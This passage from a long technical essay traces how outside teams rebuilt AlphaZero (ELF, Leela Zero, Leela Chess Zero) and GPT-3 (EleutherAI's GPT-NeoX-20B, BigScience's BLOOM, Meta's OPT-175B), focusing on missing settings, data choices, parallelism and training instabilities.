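Some of the hardest problems, including one with batch normalization, did not involve a missing number. DeepMind's network uses this standard technique to rescale its internal signals to a common range. During training, the software calculates the mean and spread of the signals from the current batch of positions. During play, it uses stored figures, which most software keeps as a running average over recent training steps. Because the weights change with each step, the running average describes a slightly older network.

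ELF's developers found that stale batch normalization statistics made the program play noticeably worse. They fixed the problem by pausing after every 1,000 training steps, running 50 batches through the current network and storing a plain average of the statistics. They also added this option to PyTorch so that later users could switch it on. DeepMind's layer-by-layer description specified batch normalization but contained no warning that the usual implementation could cause this problem.

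Two other problems came from the way a self-play system selects its own data:

- **Resignation.** To save time, the program resigns games it considers lost. Early in training, the network overestimated white's chances, so black resigned too soon. The buffer filled with white wins, which could have reinforced the mistake. ELF's developers corrected for this by sampling equal numbers of black and white wins.
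- **Testing.** If a server requests 1,000 test games and counts the first 400 to finish, it counts too many short games. Tian and colleagues warn that this can bias the result significantly.

Mistakes of this kind are hard to notice because the program can still learn despite them. The team once accidentally divided the part of the training signal that teaches move probabilities by 362, the number of possible moves including a pass. The program still reached the level of a strong amateur before its progress almost stopped. Tian reports in the slides *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF* that training still worked to some extent with shifted batch normalization figures, and that it succeeded about a third of the time when the positions in each batch were strongly correlated. When a reconstruction stalls at amateur level, it is therefore hard to tell whether the cause is a bug, a bad setting or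 too little training.

The ELF paper also has gaps. Its appendix describes a buffer of 500,000 games split into 50 queues of at most 4,000 games each, but those queues would hold only 200,000 games in total. Facebook released the code, so readers can check what the program did.

### Leela Chess Zero before the full paper

Leela Chess Zero, an offshoot of Leela Zero, used the same volunteer approach to rebuild AlphaZero's chess player. Its developers had an advantage over the Go projects because strong conventional chess programs were freely available. DeepMind had published AlphaZero's results against one of them, Stockfish, so outsiders could play the same opponent and compare their results. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) reports that the program first beat a human grandmaster in April 2018.

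Later that year progress stalled. *Leela in December*, a post on the Leela Chess Zero blog, describes the exploration constant as one of the "crucial details missing from the original DeepMind paper". The developers judged that their first major run, Test10, had used too low a value. Test20, which used 5.0, never really worked, and they suspended it in November. Test30 kept 5.0 and added policy sharpening to counteract its side effects.

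On 6 December 2018, a year after the preprint that the volunteers had been following, DeepMind released the full AlphaZero paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). It included pseudocode, a nearly runnable outline of the program. Over the next day Matthew Lai, a co-author, answered questions on the chess forum TalkChess in the thread *Alphazero news* (matthewlai, 2018).

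Lai copied the main settings into the thread. They included a replay buffer of one million games and an exploration constant of 1.25, which a second setting of 19,652 raises slightly as the search goes on:

*c* = 1.25 + log((1 + *N* + 19,652) / 19,652)

Here *N* is the number of visits to the position. Each search in AlphaZero's training lasted 800 visits, over which the constant rises by only about 0.04.

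These figures resolve two of the six question marks in the ELF table. Tian and colleagues first posted their paper two months later with both question marks still in place, and kept them in the conference version. They knew about the new search rule, since they mention not trying it, but they may have missed the numbers in the supplement.

The full paper and its pseudocode also changed some earlier figures. The 2017 preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave a starting learning rate of 0.2 for every game, but the pseudocode starts Go at 0.02. The reported training time for Go rose from 34 hours to 13 days, perhaps because DeepMind had trained the program again.

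### Random moves in the endgame

During self-play, AlphaZero chooses some moves at random, favoring those its search visited most, so that its games vary. According to the AlphaGo Zero paper, that program did this only for the first 30 moves and then always played the most-visited move. The AlphaZero preprint says "Moves are selected in proportion to the root visit count" and gives no limit. It refers readers to AlphaGo Zero for anything it doesn't specify, but this sentence seemed to specify the rule, so Leela's developers applied the random choice throughout the game.

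A forum user called crem pointed out that the full paper's text still mentioned no limit on the random choice of moves, while the pseudocode stopped it at move 30. Lai confirmed the 30-move limit, which counts both players' moves, so each side makes 15.

Pascutto, who also took part in the thread, explained how the misreading had damaged Leela's endgames. If the weaker side can draw by avoiding blunders for 60 more moves, but random move selection picks a losing move 1% of the time, it will lose about 45% of such games. The network learns from these results, so it comes to rate drawn endgames as promising for the stronger side. The Leela Chess Zero project also named these settings as the main cause of the program's poor endgame play.

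Lai's answer left the training setting unclear. He described the choice as a softmax and, when asked about the version used in some matches, confirmed that it made each move's chance proportional to e^(*N*/10), where *N* is the move's visit count and 10 is a setting called the temperature. He wrote that the temperature was 1 in training. If that formula also applied there, a move with 400 visits would be about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with 390. The choice would hardly be random, which doesn't fit the paper's "in proportion". He may have been using "softmax" loosely when describing training.

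### The range of values

In DeepMind's papers, a loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. Lai revealed that AlphaZero uses this scale only to train the network. The program converts each evaluation to a scale from 0 to 1 before the search uses it.

The conversion changes the effect of the exploration constant. In the earlier example, moves A and B had average values of 0.60 and 0.45. On the scale from −1 to 1, these become 0.20 and −0.10, so the gap doubles from 0.15 to 0.30. The second term of the formula stays the same because it depends only on probabilities and visits. With *c* = 1.5, A now scores 0.275 and B scores 0.20, so the search follows A, whereas the same constant led it to B on the scale from 0 to 1.

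A program that uses the wider scale therefore needs a constant twice as large to search the same way, so DeepMind's 1.25 becomes 2.5. The Leela blog gives DeepMind's value as 2.4, presumably after a similar conversion. Leela's own value was 5.0, about twice as high.

Pascutto had originally used the scale from 0 to 1, as older programs did. He changed it after other people pointed out that the AlphaZero papers used −1 to 1. Although the change followed the papers, it made his program less like DeepMind's.

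### Moves the search has not tried

PUCT needs an average value for every move, including moves the search has never visited. DeepMind's papers and pseudocode set the value of unvisited moves to 0. On a scale from −1 to 1, 0 means a draw, but on AlphaZero's scale it means a loss, and Lai confirmed that this was intended.

The difference can change which move the search tries next. If the example had a third move, C, with *P* = 0.04 and no visits, its second term at *c* = 1.5 would be 1.5 × 0.04 × 10, or 0.6. If the program counts C as a loss, C's score is 0.6 and the search selects B, at 0.75. If it counts C as a draw, worth 0.5 on this scale, C's score is 1.1 and the search tries C next. Counting untried moves as losses makes the program concentrate on moves that already look good.

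Leela's developers had done neither and instead had their program estimate the value of an untried move from the value of the position before it. Leela Chess Zero still does this, according to its *Alphazero Primer*, the project's current introduction to the method. The primer also states that AlphaZero counts untried moves as draws, so this part of the project's documentation doesn't include Lai's correction.

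### How much the gaps mattered

Another forum user, jp, asked for the exploration constant in reply to a post in which Lai defended DeepMind's decision not to release its code. Lai wrote that the program was closely tied to Google's systems and that "it's our ideas and algorithms that are important, not our implementation". Leela Chess Zero's experience is the best evidence against that view. Its developers understood the ideas, but they trained for months with random moves in the endgame and an exploration constant about twice DeepMind's. After trying the new settings for about ten days, they concluded that "AlphaZero parameters are good" and that policy sharpening was bad.

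The missing settings probably slowed Leela less than the blog's complaint of no real progress in almost six months suggests. The developers had also been fixing bugs, and they acknowledged that changing settings mid-run made the results hard to interpret. Their experiments had also delayed a planned cut in the learning rate. When they made the cut on 19 December, the network improved immediately.

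Some programs were also strong before the answers came. Leela Zero and the ELF prototype had both beaten professional Go players by May 2018, and KataGo later beat ELF while searching most of its self-play moves only briefly. In chess, forum member Kai Laskos reported on 7 December that Leela Chess Zero could already beat Stockfish 8 about as heavily as AlphaZero had, but that it needed about 2.5 times as much computing speed relative to Stockfish as AlphaZero did. This is an estimate from one user's own computer, but it suggests that the wrong settings, together with all the other differences between the programs, had made Leela less efficient without preventing it from playing at that level.

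DeepMind's results also suggest that the method doesn't depend on finely tuned settings. Silver, Hubert and colleagues used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for the exploration noise and the learning rate schedule. But they already had a set of values that worked, which the rebuilders were still looking for.

Tanksley and Wunsch argue that the missing code has a benefit, because similar results from a program written by outsiders confirm the original finding more convincingly than rerunning DeepMind's code would. This is reasonable, since rerunning the code would reproduce any hidden error in it. However, they leave out the pseudocode and Lai's answers, which made the later versions of Leela Chess Zero less independent. They also write that DeepMind withheld the network architecture, although the AlphaGo Zero paper specifies it layer by layer.

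Leela's developers needed much less contact with the original team than Collins's laser builders did. Lai answered the questions about random moves, the range of values and untried moves in a few sentences on a public forum. DeepMind could have published these details in 2017, and nobody had to watch its engineers work to understand them. The stale batch normalization statistics come closer to tacit knowledge, because most programmers would not have thought to describe what caused the problem. ELF's developers found and fixed it without DeepMind's help.

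## Case reports of EleutherAI and BLOOM building toward an open GPT-3

Home computers like those that had powered Leela Zero could not train an open GPT-3, because training a language model of that size keeps a cluster of closely linked chips busy for months. Two open collaborations tried to build one. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, started in July 2020, about five weeks after the GPT-3 paper appeared, and its largest model had a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. BigScience, which had time on a French public supercomputer, trained BLOOM, a model of GPT-3's full size, in dozens of languages instead of mainly English. As with the Go programs, most of the evidence comes from the builders.

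### EleutherAI's search for computing power

EleutherAI's *FAQ* traces the project to 3 July 2020, when Connor Leahy posted a link to a new paper in an online chat group and suggested giving OpenAI "a run for their money". Leo Gao took the suggestion seriously, and the two founded EleutherAI with Sid Black. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall in *EleutherAI* that most of the early members, who worked without pay, were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.

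Leahy had once tried to replicate GPT-2, and he still had free access to TPUs through a Google programme for researchers. Google could interrupt the work whenever it wanted the chips back. By late October the group had experimented with models of up to 100 billion parameters, but the largest one it had fully trained had 1.3 billion. VentureBeat reported in early 2021 that the team had concluded a model like GPT-3 would take at least two years on these TPUs.

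EleutherAI also considered pooling volunteers' GPUs, as Leela Zero had done, but decided against it. Separate computers can play separate games of Go, but chips training a language model ordinarily have to combine their results before each new step, so home internet connections would leave them idle most of the time. The group also doubted that volunteers could supply more computing power than it already had, and existing methods offered no protection against people who sent in bad results.

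At the end of 2020, CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out GPUs, offered EleutherAI the use of its hardware without payment. CoreWeave wanted an open model that its customers could use, and EleutherAI promised to publish the weights, make a smaller distilled version and thank the company prominently. EleutherAI aimed to reproduce the full GPT-3. In January 2021 EleutherAI (2021) announced on its home page that it was adapting its GPU code to models of more than 200 billion parameters, and the instructions published with the code gave 175 billion as the goal. The founders hoped to finish as early as August.

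In a retrospective on its first year, EleutherAI (2021) reported that its code could already handle 175 billion parameters but that a global GPU shortage had left it with no hardware to run it on. CoreWeave did not finish the cluster until the second half of 2021.

### The Pile

EleutherAI also had to replace GPT-3's training text, which OpenAI had not released. About ten people spent months assembling a substitute. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as 825 GiB of text (almost 900 billion bytes) from 22 sources.

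| Source of text | Share of GPT-3's training mix | Share of the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 60% | 18% |
| Web pages found through links on Reddit | 22% | 10% |
| Books | 16% | 15% |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 2% |
| Scientific papers, code, court opinions, subtitles and other sources | none listed | 55% |

The GPT-3 paper still helped with several of these choices. Gao and colleagues followed OpenAI in repeating the better sources, so that a model trains on Wikipedia three times for every pass through Common Crawl. They rebuilt OpenAI's collection of linked web pages, also using Reddit votes as a sign of quality. They added computer code partly because GPT-3 could write plausible code even though OpenAI had not deliberately collected any.

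EleutherAI had to put together other parts of the training data itself. Common Crawl offers plain text already extracted from its web pages, but EleutherAI found the quality poor and extracted the text again from the original pages. For books, it relied mainly on Books3, a copy of the contents of a private file-sharing site. The shares of books in the table are close, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the books themselves were similar.

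This makes it hard to learn much about OpenAI's description by comparing the finished models. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) write in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that the training data is almost certainly the largest unknown in comparing their model with GPT-3. The Pile did save later groups the work of assembling a training dataset. CoreWeave lists several large commercial models that used it, including AI21's 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1.

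### GPT-Neo, GPT-J and the sizes of OpenAI's models

While EleutherAI waited for GPUs, it used the TPUs to train smaller models on the Pile. The first two, both named GPT-Neo, had 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The developers had struggled with Mesh TensorFlow, a poorly documented Google library for splitting models across chips. They regarded the GPT-Neo models as practice and left them in storage for months before releasing them on 21 March 2021. For the next model, GPT-J, Ben Wang wrote a simpler program with JAX, a newer Google library. GPT-J had 6 billion parameters and came out in June 2021. Wang announced that it performed about as well as GPT-3's 6.7-billion-parameter version and as Curie, one of OpenAI's commercial models.

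OpenAI offered four such models, named Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, without stating their sizes. Outsiders could send them text and read the results but could not inspect them. Gao estimated their sizes from their test scores. He used EleutherAI's testing software to run some of the tests from the GPT-3 paper on the four models, then looked for the closest match among the scores the paper reported for its eight model sizes. The table shows his results on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. The last column gives the sizes that Gao and colleagues had assumed a few months earlier in *The Pile*.

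| Product | Its HellaSwag score | Closest GPT-3 model | That model's published score | Earlier assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 43.4% | 350 million | 43.6% | 2.7 billion |
| Babbage | 54.5% | 1.3 billion | 54.7% | 6.7 billion |
| Curie | 68.5% | 6.7 billion | 67.4% | 13 billion |
| Davinci | 78.1% | 175 billion | 78.9% | 175 billion |

The scores rule out the earlier assumption for Ada, since OpenAI's 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 62.8%. The evidence against it is weaker for Curie, whose score lies between those of the 6.7-billion and 13-billion models (67.4% and 70.9%). On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Curie is much closer to the smaller model. Gao cautioned on EleutherAI's blog that the match was suggestive but not "ironclad evidence", because OpenAI might have trained its products further and his versions of the tests differed slightly from OpenAI's.

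The estimates mattered because readers can learn little about a method from a comparison with Curie unless they know how large Curie is. CoreWeave later listed Curie at 1.25 billion parameters. If Gao was right, that figure made OpenAI's model seem to achieve its results with about a fifth of the parameters it actually had.

### GPT-NeoX-20B

CoreWeave finally delivered a cluster of 12 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. The group had never worked with the cluster's fast internal network and needed two weeks to get acceptable speed out of it. Then, in their hurry to begin, the developers forgot to plan enough disk space for the saved copies of the model. They planned to move old copies to other storage by hand but forgot more than once, and each time the run crashed and they had to repair the damage. Nothing in the GPT-3 paper would have prevented either the network or the storage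 problem, both of which EleutherAI described in a second retrospective.

Black and colleagues based their design on GPT-3 but made several changes. One concerned attention, the operation that lets the model draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. The network computes two lists of numbers for every token, a query and a key. To decide how much the token at position *m* should draw on the token at position *n*, it multiplies the query at *m* by the key at *n*, number by number, and adds up the results. This score alone ignores word order, so GPT-3 learns a separate list of numbers for each position and adds it to the numbers representing the token there, before the first layer.

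GPT-NeoX-20B used rotary embeddings instead, a method that other researchers had published in 2021. It treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs and each pair as a point on a plane. It then rotates pair *i* of a token at position *m* by the angle *m* × θᵢ, where

θᵢ = 10000^(−2*i*/*d*)

and *d* is the length of the part of the list that it rotates. Turning a query by *m*θ and a key by *n*θ changes the angle between them by (*m* − *n*)θ. The score therefore depends on how far apart the two tokens are and not on where they stand in the text. EleutherAI rotated only the first quarter of each list, which its early experiments suggested was the best balance between performance and speed.

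EleutherAI also ran two parts of each layer at the same time and added their results, whereas GPT-3 runs them one after the other. This lets GPUs that share a layer exchange results less often, and it had raised speed by 15% in the program that trained GPT-J. EleutherAI also designed a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, to handle the long runs of spaces in computer code. It turns one short function into 39 tokens, while the GPT-2 tokenizer, which GPT-3 also used, needs 55. In a draft released with the weights, Black and colleagues report that the new tokenizer needs about 10% fewer tokens than GPT-2's for a sample of the Pile.

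Only one of the main changes involved a gap in OpenAI's description, which lacked detail on GPT-3's sparse attention layers. EleutherAI connected every token to all earlier ones in every layer. It said it did this for simplicity, and the available software for sparse layers had also failed to work with recent versions of Nvidia's tools.

The group based its training settings on the GPT-3 paper because testing many settings on a model of this size was impractical. It copied the batch size of OpenAI's largest model and chose a learning rate between those of OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter models, which were 0.0001 and 0.00006. The text of Black and colleagues' paper gives the rate as 0.0000097, which is outside that range, but the full list of settings in the appendix gives 0.000097. Anyone who relied on the text alone would use a learning rate ten times too low. Black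 and colleagues also write that the borrowed settings were "almost certainly" no longer optimal for their altered design.

The code also contained a mistake. The team had meant two parts of each layer to share one normalisation step, which rescales their inputs, but the code gave each part its own. By the time anyone noticed, training was too far along to restart. Small experiments later suggested that the mistake made no difference.

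EleutherAI had planned to stop after one pass through the Pile, but the model was still improving, so training continued until late January 2022. The group released the weights on 9 February. Training had taken 1,830 hours, or 76 days, and testing and evaluation had used the equivalent of another 920. The published settings imply 150,000 steps of 3.15 million tokens each:

6 × 20 billion parameters × 472 billion tokens ≈ 5.7 × 10²² FLOP

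That is about 18% of GPT-3's training compute, though other estimates go as high as 30%. Calculating the share from GPU speed gives 24%, since each GPU carried out 117 trillion operations a second, for a total of 7.4 × 10²² FLOP across all the GPUs over the whole run. Most of the gap between 18% and 24% probably comes from a standard memory-saving technique, in which the software discards intermediate results and recalculates them when needed. This adds about a third to the arithmetic without any further training.

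At the same speed, training a model with GPT-3's parameter and token counts would have taken the 96 GPUs about 14 months. EleutherAI never attempted it. After the release, several leading members left. Leahy founded a company, Conjecture, and Gao and Wang joined OpenAI. EleutherAI explained in its second retrospective that it is hard to keep volunteers who have learned skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. By the end of 2022, other groups had released models of GPT-3's size, and EleutherAI's remaining members turned to studying models instead.

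Leahy told InfoQ (2021) that models like GPT-3 are "simple and theoretically straight-forward". Black and colleagues go further and argue that the most valuable lesson of GPT-3 was that scaling up a language model works at all. They think the implementation hardly matters, since many groups had built their own large models within two years. Collins made a similar point about lasers. But nearly all of those groups were companies with experienced staff and large budgets. EleutherAI is a better test because its members had neither, and its history mostly supports Leahy's view. The group understood the method from the beginning, and a lack of chips delayed it longer than any missing detail did. However, having code that can handle 175 billion parameters doesn't guarantee a successful run, so the group's experience can't settle whether it would have met further obstacles at full size.

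### Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed

Black and colleagues built their code on two free software packages, Megatron-LM from Nvidia and DeepSpeed from Microsoft, and BigScience later used both. These packages let a group train a model far too large for one GPU, and the GPT-3 paper gives little help with how to do that.

The basic difficulty is memory. Each parameter usually needs about 16 bytes during training: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages used by the optimiser. A model with 175 billion parameters therefore needs about 2.8 trillion bytes, the entire memory of 35 80 GB A100s, before processing any text.

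GPT-NeoX-20B shows how the packages divide the load:

1. Megatron-LM splits the calculations within each layer between two GPUs. This is tensor parallelism. These GPUs have to exchange results constantly, so they need to be in the same server.
2. DeepSpeed divides the model's 44 layers into four groups and passes the results from one group to the next, as on an assembly line. This is pipeline parallelism. With two GPUs for each group, one copy of the model fills the eight GPUs of a server.
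3. The 12 servers each hold a copy and process different text. After every step they combine their corrections, so that all copies stay identical. This is data parallelism.
4. Twelve identical copies waste memory. A part of DeepSpeed called ZeRO makes each server store only a twelfth of the optimiser's 12 bytes per parameter. The load on each server falls from about 320 billion bytes, which is all the memory its GPUs have, to about 100 billion.

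Megatron-LM also contains low-level routines that combine several small operations into one. A GPU can often calculate faster than it can fetch numbers from memory, so it saves time by finishing several operations on the same numbers before writing them back. Nvidia and Microsoft had published their packages for reasons unrelated to rebuilding GPT-3.

### BLOOM and its grant of computing time

BigScience began with a grant from GENCI, the French agency for scientific computing, for time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer operated by the national research centre CNRS. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan et al., 2022) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and language researchers in France started the collaboration and then opened it to others. More than 1,200 people registered, and hundreds contributed directly. They divided the work among 30 groups, in areas ranging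 from data and engineering to law.

BLOOM is only loosely a rebuild of GPT-3, since the goal was an open multilingual model comparable to the latest systems. At 176 billion parameters, it is almost exactly the same size as GPT-3. Training it on 366 billion tokens took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a quarter more than GPT-3 took.

BLOOM's final training run used 384 A100 GPUs in 48 servers, with four more servers in reserve. Le Scao and colleagues report that it took about three and a half months and 1,082,990 hours of computing. If these are GPU-hours, they equal about 117 days on 384 GPUs, or 108 days if the reserve servers are included, which is closer to the reported duration. The run went fairly smoothly, apart from one or two GPU failures a week and a few stoppages of five to ten hours. BigScience published a running log of it.

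The final run produced only about 37% of the project's estimated carbon emissions. Earlier training runs, evaluation and other computing produced the rest. Emissions are an imperfect measure of computing, but the figure suggests that the grant had to cover much more computing than the formula predicts for a single successful run.

### The ROOTS dataset

BigScience's training text, ROOTS, contains 1.6 trillion bytes in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. About 30% of it is English, 16% Chinese, 13% French, 11% Spanish, and 11% code. Some languages are barely present. Chitumbuka, a language of southern Africa, has only 170,000 bytes, less than a short novel.

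The organisers deliberately departed from OpenAI's approach to data. Le Scao and colleagues argue that automatic quality filters carry hidden preferences, and cite research finding that using Reddit links as a sign of quality tilts a model towards American views. BigScience instead relied on people to choose sources. Participants proposed 252, many at events held with groups such as Masakhane, a community of African language researchers. Any three people fluent in a language could add it if they agreed to choose its sources and guide their processing. Fluent speakers also set the thresholds for the filters that removed spam and garbled text. These sources weren't enough for a model of BLOOM's size, so 38% of ROOTS came from OSCAR, an existing collection based on Common Crawl.

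ROOTS is much better documented than GPT-3's data, but outsiders cannot download all of it. BigScience could freely distribute only 223 of the corpus's 498 parts because of licences, privacy and agreements with the owners. It invited researchers to apply for access to the rest.

The choice of languages also limits what can be learned about the GPT-3 paper from BLOOM. If English makes up the same share of BLOOM's tokens as of its bytes, BLOOM was trained on around 110 billion tokens of English, against nearly 300 billion for GPT-3. It could score lower on an English test simply because it had less English training data.

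### Preliminary experiments

BigScience tested alternatives to GPT-3's design instead of copying it exactly. It ran the tests on smaller models, mostly with 1.3 billion parameters, and judged each design by how well the models handled new tasks without examples. It used 29 tasks from EleutherAI's testing software and nine from another collection. It considered only designs that widely used software could already train at scale.

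In the experiments, models that predict each token from the ones before it, as GPT-3 does, did best immediately after training, which confirmed OpenAI's most basic decision. To represent word order, BigScience chose ALiBi, another published method, which lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to their distance, at a different rate in each attention head. ALiBi did better in these tests than GPT-3's learned positions and the rotary embeddings that EleutherAI preferred. EleutherAI and BigScience replaced the same part of GPT-3 in different ways and still trained large working models, which suggests that a rebuilder doesn't need to know every detail of the original architecture.

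However, Le Scao and colleagues acknowledge that their results at 1.3 billion parameters may not apply to BLOOM. They cite later research in which language models began to behave differently above 6.7 billion parameters.

The worst technical problem appeared only at larger scale. In trials with 104 billion parameters on V100s, an older type of Nvidia GPU, training repeatedly broke down and could not recover. Changing the optimiser's settings didn't help, but adding an extra normalisation step at the start of the network did. BigScience kept this step for BLOOM to be safe, although the smaller experiments showed that it slightly hurt performance.

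The likely cause was float16, the number format used in the V100 trials, which stores each number in 16 bits and cannot represent anything above 65,504. Larger values overflow, and the errors spread through the network. The A100 also supports bfloat16, which uses 16 bits too but trades some precision for a much larger range. The problem disappeared with bfloat16, so the extra step may have been unnecessary. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in half precision on V100s, so its engineers evidently had a way to avoid the problem. BigScience did not need to find it because it had access to A100s by 2022.

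### What each project took from elsewhere

| | GPT-NeoX-20B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| From the GPT-3 paper | Basic design, batch size, learning rate by interpolation, repetition of better sources | Basic design, learning rate, most optimiser settings |
| From other published work | Rotary embeddings, Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | ALiBi, Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed, OSCAR, EleutherAI's tests |
| From donors | 96 GPUs from CoreWeave, after earlier work on Google's TPUs | Time on 384 GPUs from the French state |
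| From people | Unpaid volunteers | Hundreds of contributors, including authors of the software |

The GPT-3 paper's list of training settings was useful to BigScience in building BLOOM. BLOOM uses the same learning rate as the largest GPT-3 model, 0.00006, and also reaches it gradually over the first 375 million tokens. The main optimiser settings are the same too. BigScience chose different proportions for the network, giving BLOOM 70 layers instead of GPT-3's 96 and making each layer wider.

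The projects differed most in the people they could call on. Le Scao and colleagues' list of engineering contributors includes the researchers who led the papers on Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and ZeRO. It also includes Tim Dettmers, whose software library recommended the extra normalisation step, and Shaden Smith, who led a paper on Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Nvidia and Microsoft that was three times the size of BLOOM. BigScience therefore had help from people who had already solved the problem of training at this scale, much as Collins's laser builders did, but they had solved it at companies other than OpenAI.

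Neither project reports technical help from the GPT-3 team. Black and colleagues thank John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, but only for comments on a draft of their paper. No lead author of Megatron-LM or DeepSpeed is among EleutherAI's listed contributors either. EleutherAI's members taught themselves to use the published code, although their model was a ninth the size of BLOOM.

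## The daily record of training OPT-175B

In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, another open counterpart to GPT-3, along with its training code and a 114-page logbook kept by the engineers on call. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) describes a series of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, intended to "roughly match the performance and sizes" of OpenAI's models. Anyone could download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, but researchers had to ask Meta for the largest. In Meta's own tests, the models came close to GPT-3 on average.

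Meta AI published the logbook as part of a wider release. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, the company promised all its notes on the development process. Susan Zhang, the OPT paper's first author, also described the work at a machine learning workshop in December 2022. Teague's *Has It Trained Yet?* (2022) contains unofficial minutes of her talk.

### The team and its settings

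According to Teague, the project had five engineers, three months, about 1,000 GPUs and a target of 300 billion training tokens, the same as GPT-3. The engineers calculated that training would take 33 days without interruptions, which left about two months for design and tuning. According to a forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, nine people appear in the logbook, and the paper has 19 authors. The five engineers may have been the core team, with others taking shifts.

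The OPT team had experience with large language models. Meta had already released ordinary models of up to 13 billion parameters and a sparse model with 1.1 trillion, only some of which are used for each token. Mikel Artetxe, the lead author of the paper on those models, is also an author of the OPT paper. The OPT paper does not list anyone's earlier employers, so readers can't use it to rule out know-how carried over from OpenAI.

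Zhang and colleagues took most of their settings from the GPT-3 paper, partly to reduce the risk of instability:

| Setting | OPT-175B | Relation to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the network | 96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide | Same |
| Optimiser's averaging settings | 0.9 and 0.95 | Same |
| Weight decay, a slight pull of every weight towards zero | 0.1 | Same |
| Tokenizer | GPT-2's | Same |
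| Peak learning rate | 0.00012 | Twice as high |
| Batch size | 2 million tokens | Smaller (GPT-3 used 3.2 million) |
| Spread of the initial random weights | 0.006 | Taken from Nvidia's Megatron-LM code |
| Training text | About 180 billion tokens, including parts of the Pile | Different |

Before training starts, the software sets the network's weights to random numbers around zero, and their spread (the standard deviation) affects whether a large model trains at all. OpenAI referred readers to its GPT-2 paper for the method of initialisation, but Meta's engineers found a value for the standard deviation in an example script that Nvidia had published for training a model of GPT-3's size.

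BigScience learned how much this setting matters from its failed trials with 104 billion parameters. In its working notes on the BLOOM run, BigScience's *tr11 176B ML*, the engineers report that they couldn't get past the first few thousand steps until they realised that the software's default spread of 0.02 was far too large. They then borrowed a formula from the paper on Nvidia and Microsoft's 530-billion-parameter model:

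spread = √(1 / (3 × width of a layer))

For BLOOM, whose layers are 14,336 wide, this gives 0.0048. For OPT it would give 0.0052, close to the value Meta used. Both groups had therefore filled the same gap with help from Nvidia's publications. In the BLOOM paper, Le Scao and colleagues instead credit an extra normalisation step with rescuing the 104-billion-parameter trials, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

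### From ten false starts to run 12

Meta's engineers spent the first month, probably October 2021, on about ten false starts. They began with settings from their lab's other work, then tried less weight decay, values closer to GPT-3's and different limits on the size of each update. They often went back to an earlier configuration. They also found a bug in their tensor parallelism code. According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, course notes based partly on the logbook, the bug wasted some of the early tuning runs because their results came from faulty code.

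The team also ran smaller models to test its code and data. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, some parts of the Pile caused spikes in the gradient (the corrections the software calculates for the weights at each step), so the engineers left those parts out. They also found the Pile "particularly full of duplicate documents". Removing duplicates left only about 180 billion tokens, so the model had to go through the text about 1.7 times to reach 300 billion.

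Such small trials could catch problems with data but would miss many of the later problems. Zhang told the workshop that problems with stability and the computing system were often hard to reproduce at smaller scale. The abstract of a talk at the engineering conference @Scale also lists the limits of small experiments among the project's lessons.

Run 11 was the first attempt at full training. The reference page *OPT-175B* gives 5 November 2021 as the start of training, which is probably the start of this run. The engineers soon had to stop and restart it several times. They tightened the limit on corrections and changed two parts of the network:

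- They replaced GeLU, the function that each layer applies to its intermediate results, with ReLU, a simpler one that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone.
- They gave the model learned positions, as in GPT-3, where they had been using a fixed mathematical pattern to represent word order.

The second change brought OPT closer to GPT-3, but the first took it further away, because GPT-3 uses GeLU. BigScience had compared several activation functions and concluded that GeLU offered the best combination of quality and speed. After watching its measurements, Meta's engineers abandoned run 11 and started run 12, which produced the final model after many more restarts.

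### Loss divergence and loss scaling

The engineers mainly watched the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In BLOOM's log, for example, the average loss was 1.98 at the end of the first pass through the data, which corresponds to a typical probability of *e*^(−1.98), or about one in seven.

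The loss normally falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. In a loss divergence, it climbs and does not recover, because each correction makes the model worse. The engineers then have to return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the whole training state, and change something before continuing.

OPT's divergences were connected to the way the team stored numbers. It kept the weights in float16, the format that had probably troubled BigScience's trials. Besides its upper limit, float16 has a lower one. Positive numbers much smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ become zero, and many gradients are that small. Loss scaling avoids this in three steps:

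1. The software multiplies the loss by a scale factor, say 1,024, before it calculates the gradient. Every entry in the gradient then becomes 1,024 times larger, so an entry of 10⁻⁸, which would have become zero, is stored as about 10⁻⁵.
2. The software converts the gradient to a more precise format, divides it by 1,024 and uses the result to adjust the weights.
3. If any entry has exceeded the upper limit, the software skips that adjustment and lowers the scale factor. After a long stretch without trouble, it raises the factor again.

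A drop in this factor below 1 is also a warning sign, because it means gradients have become so large that the software must shrink them to fit them into float16. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, the factor tended to crash to zero and the outputs of the network's last layer suddenly grew. They therefore restarted from a checkpoint at which the factor was still at least 1 and after which the outputs had been shrinking. They also lowered the learning rate, and the training recovered.

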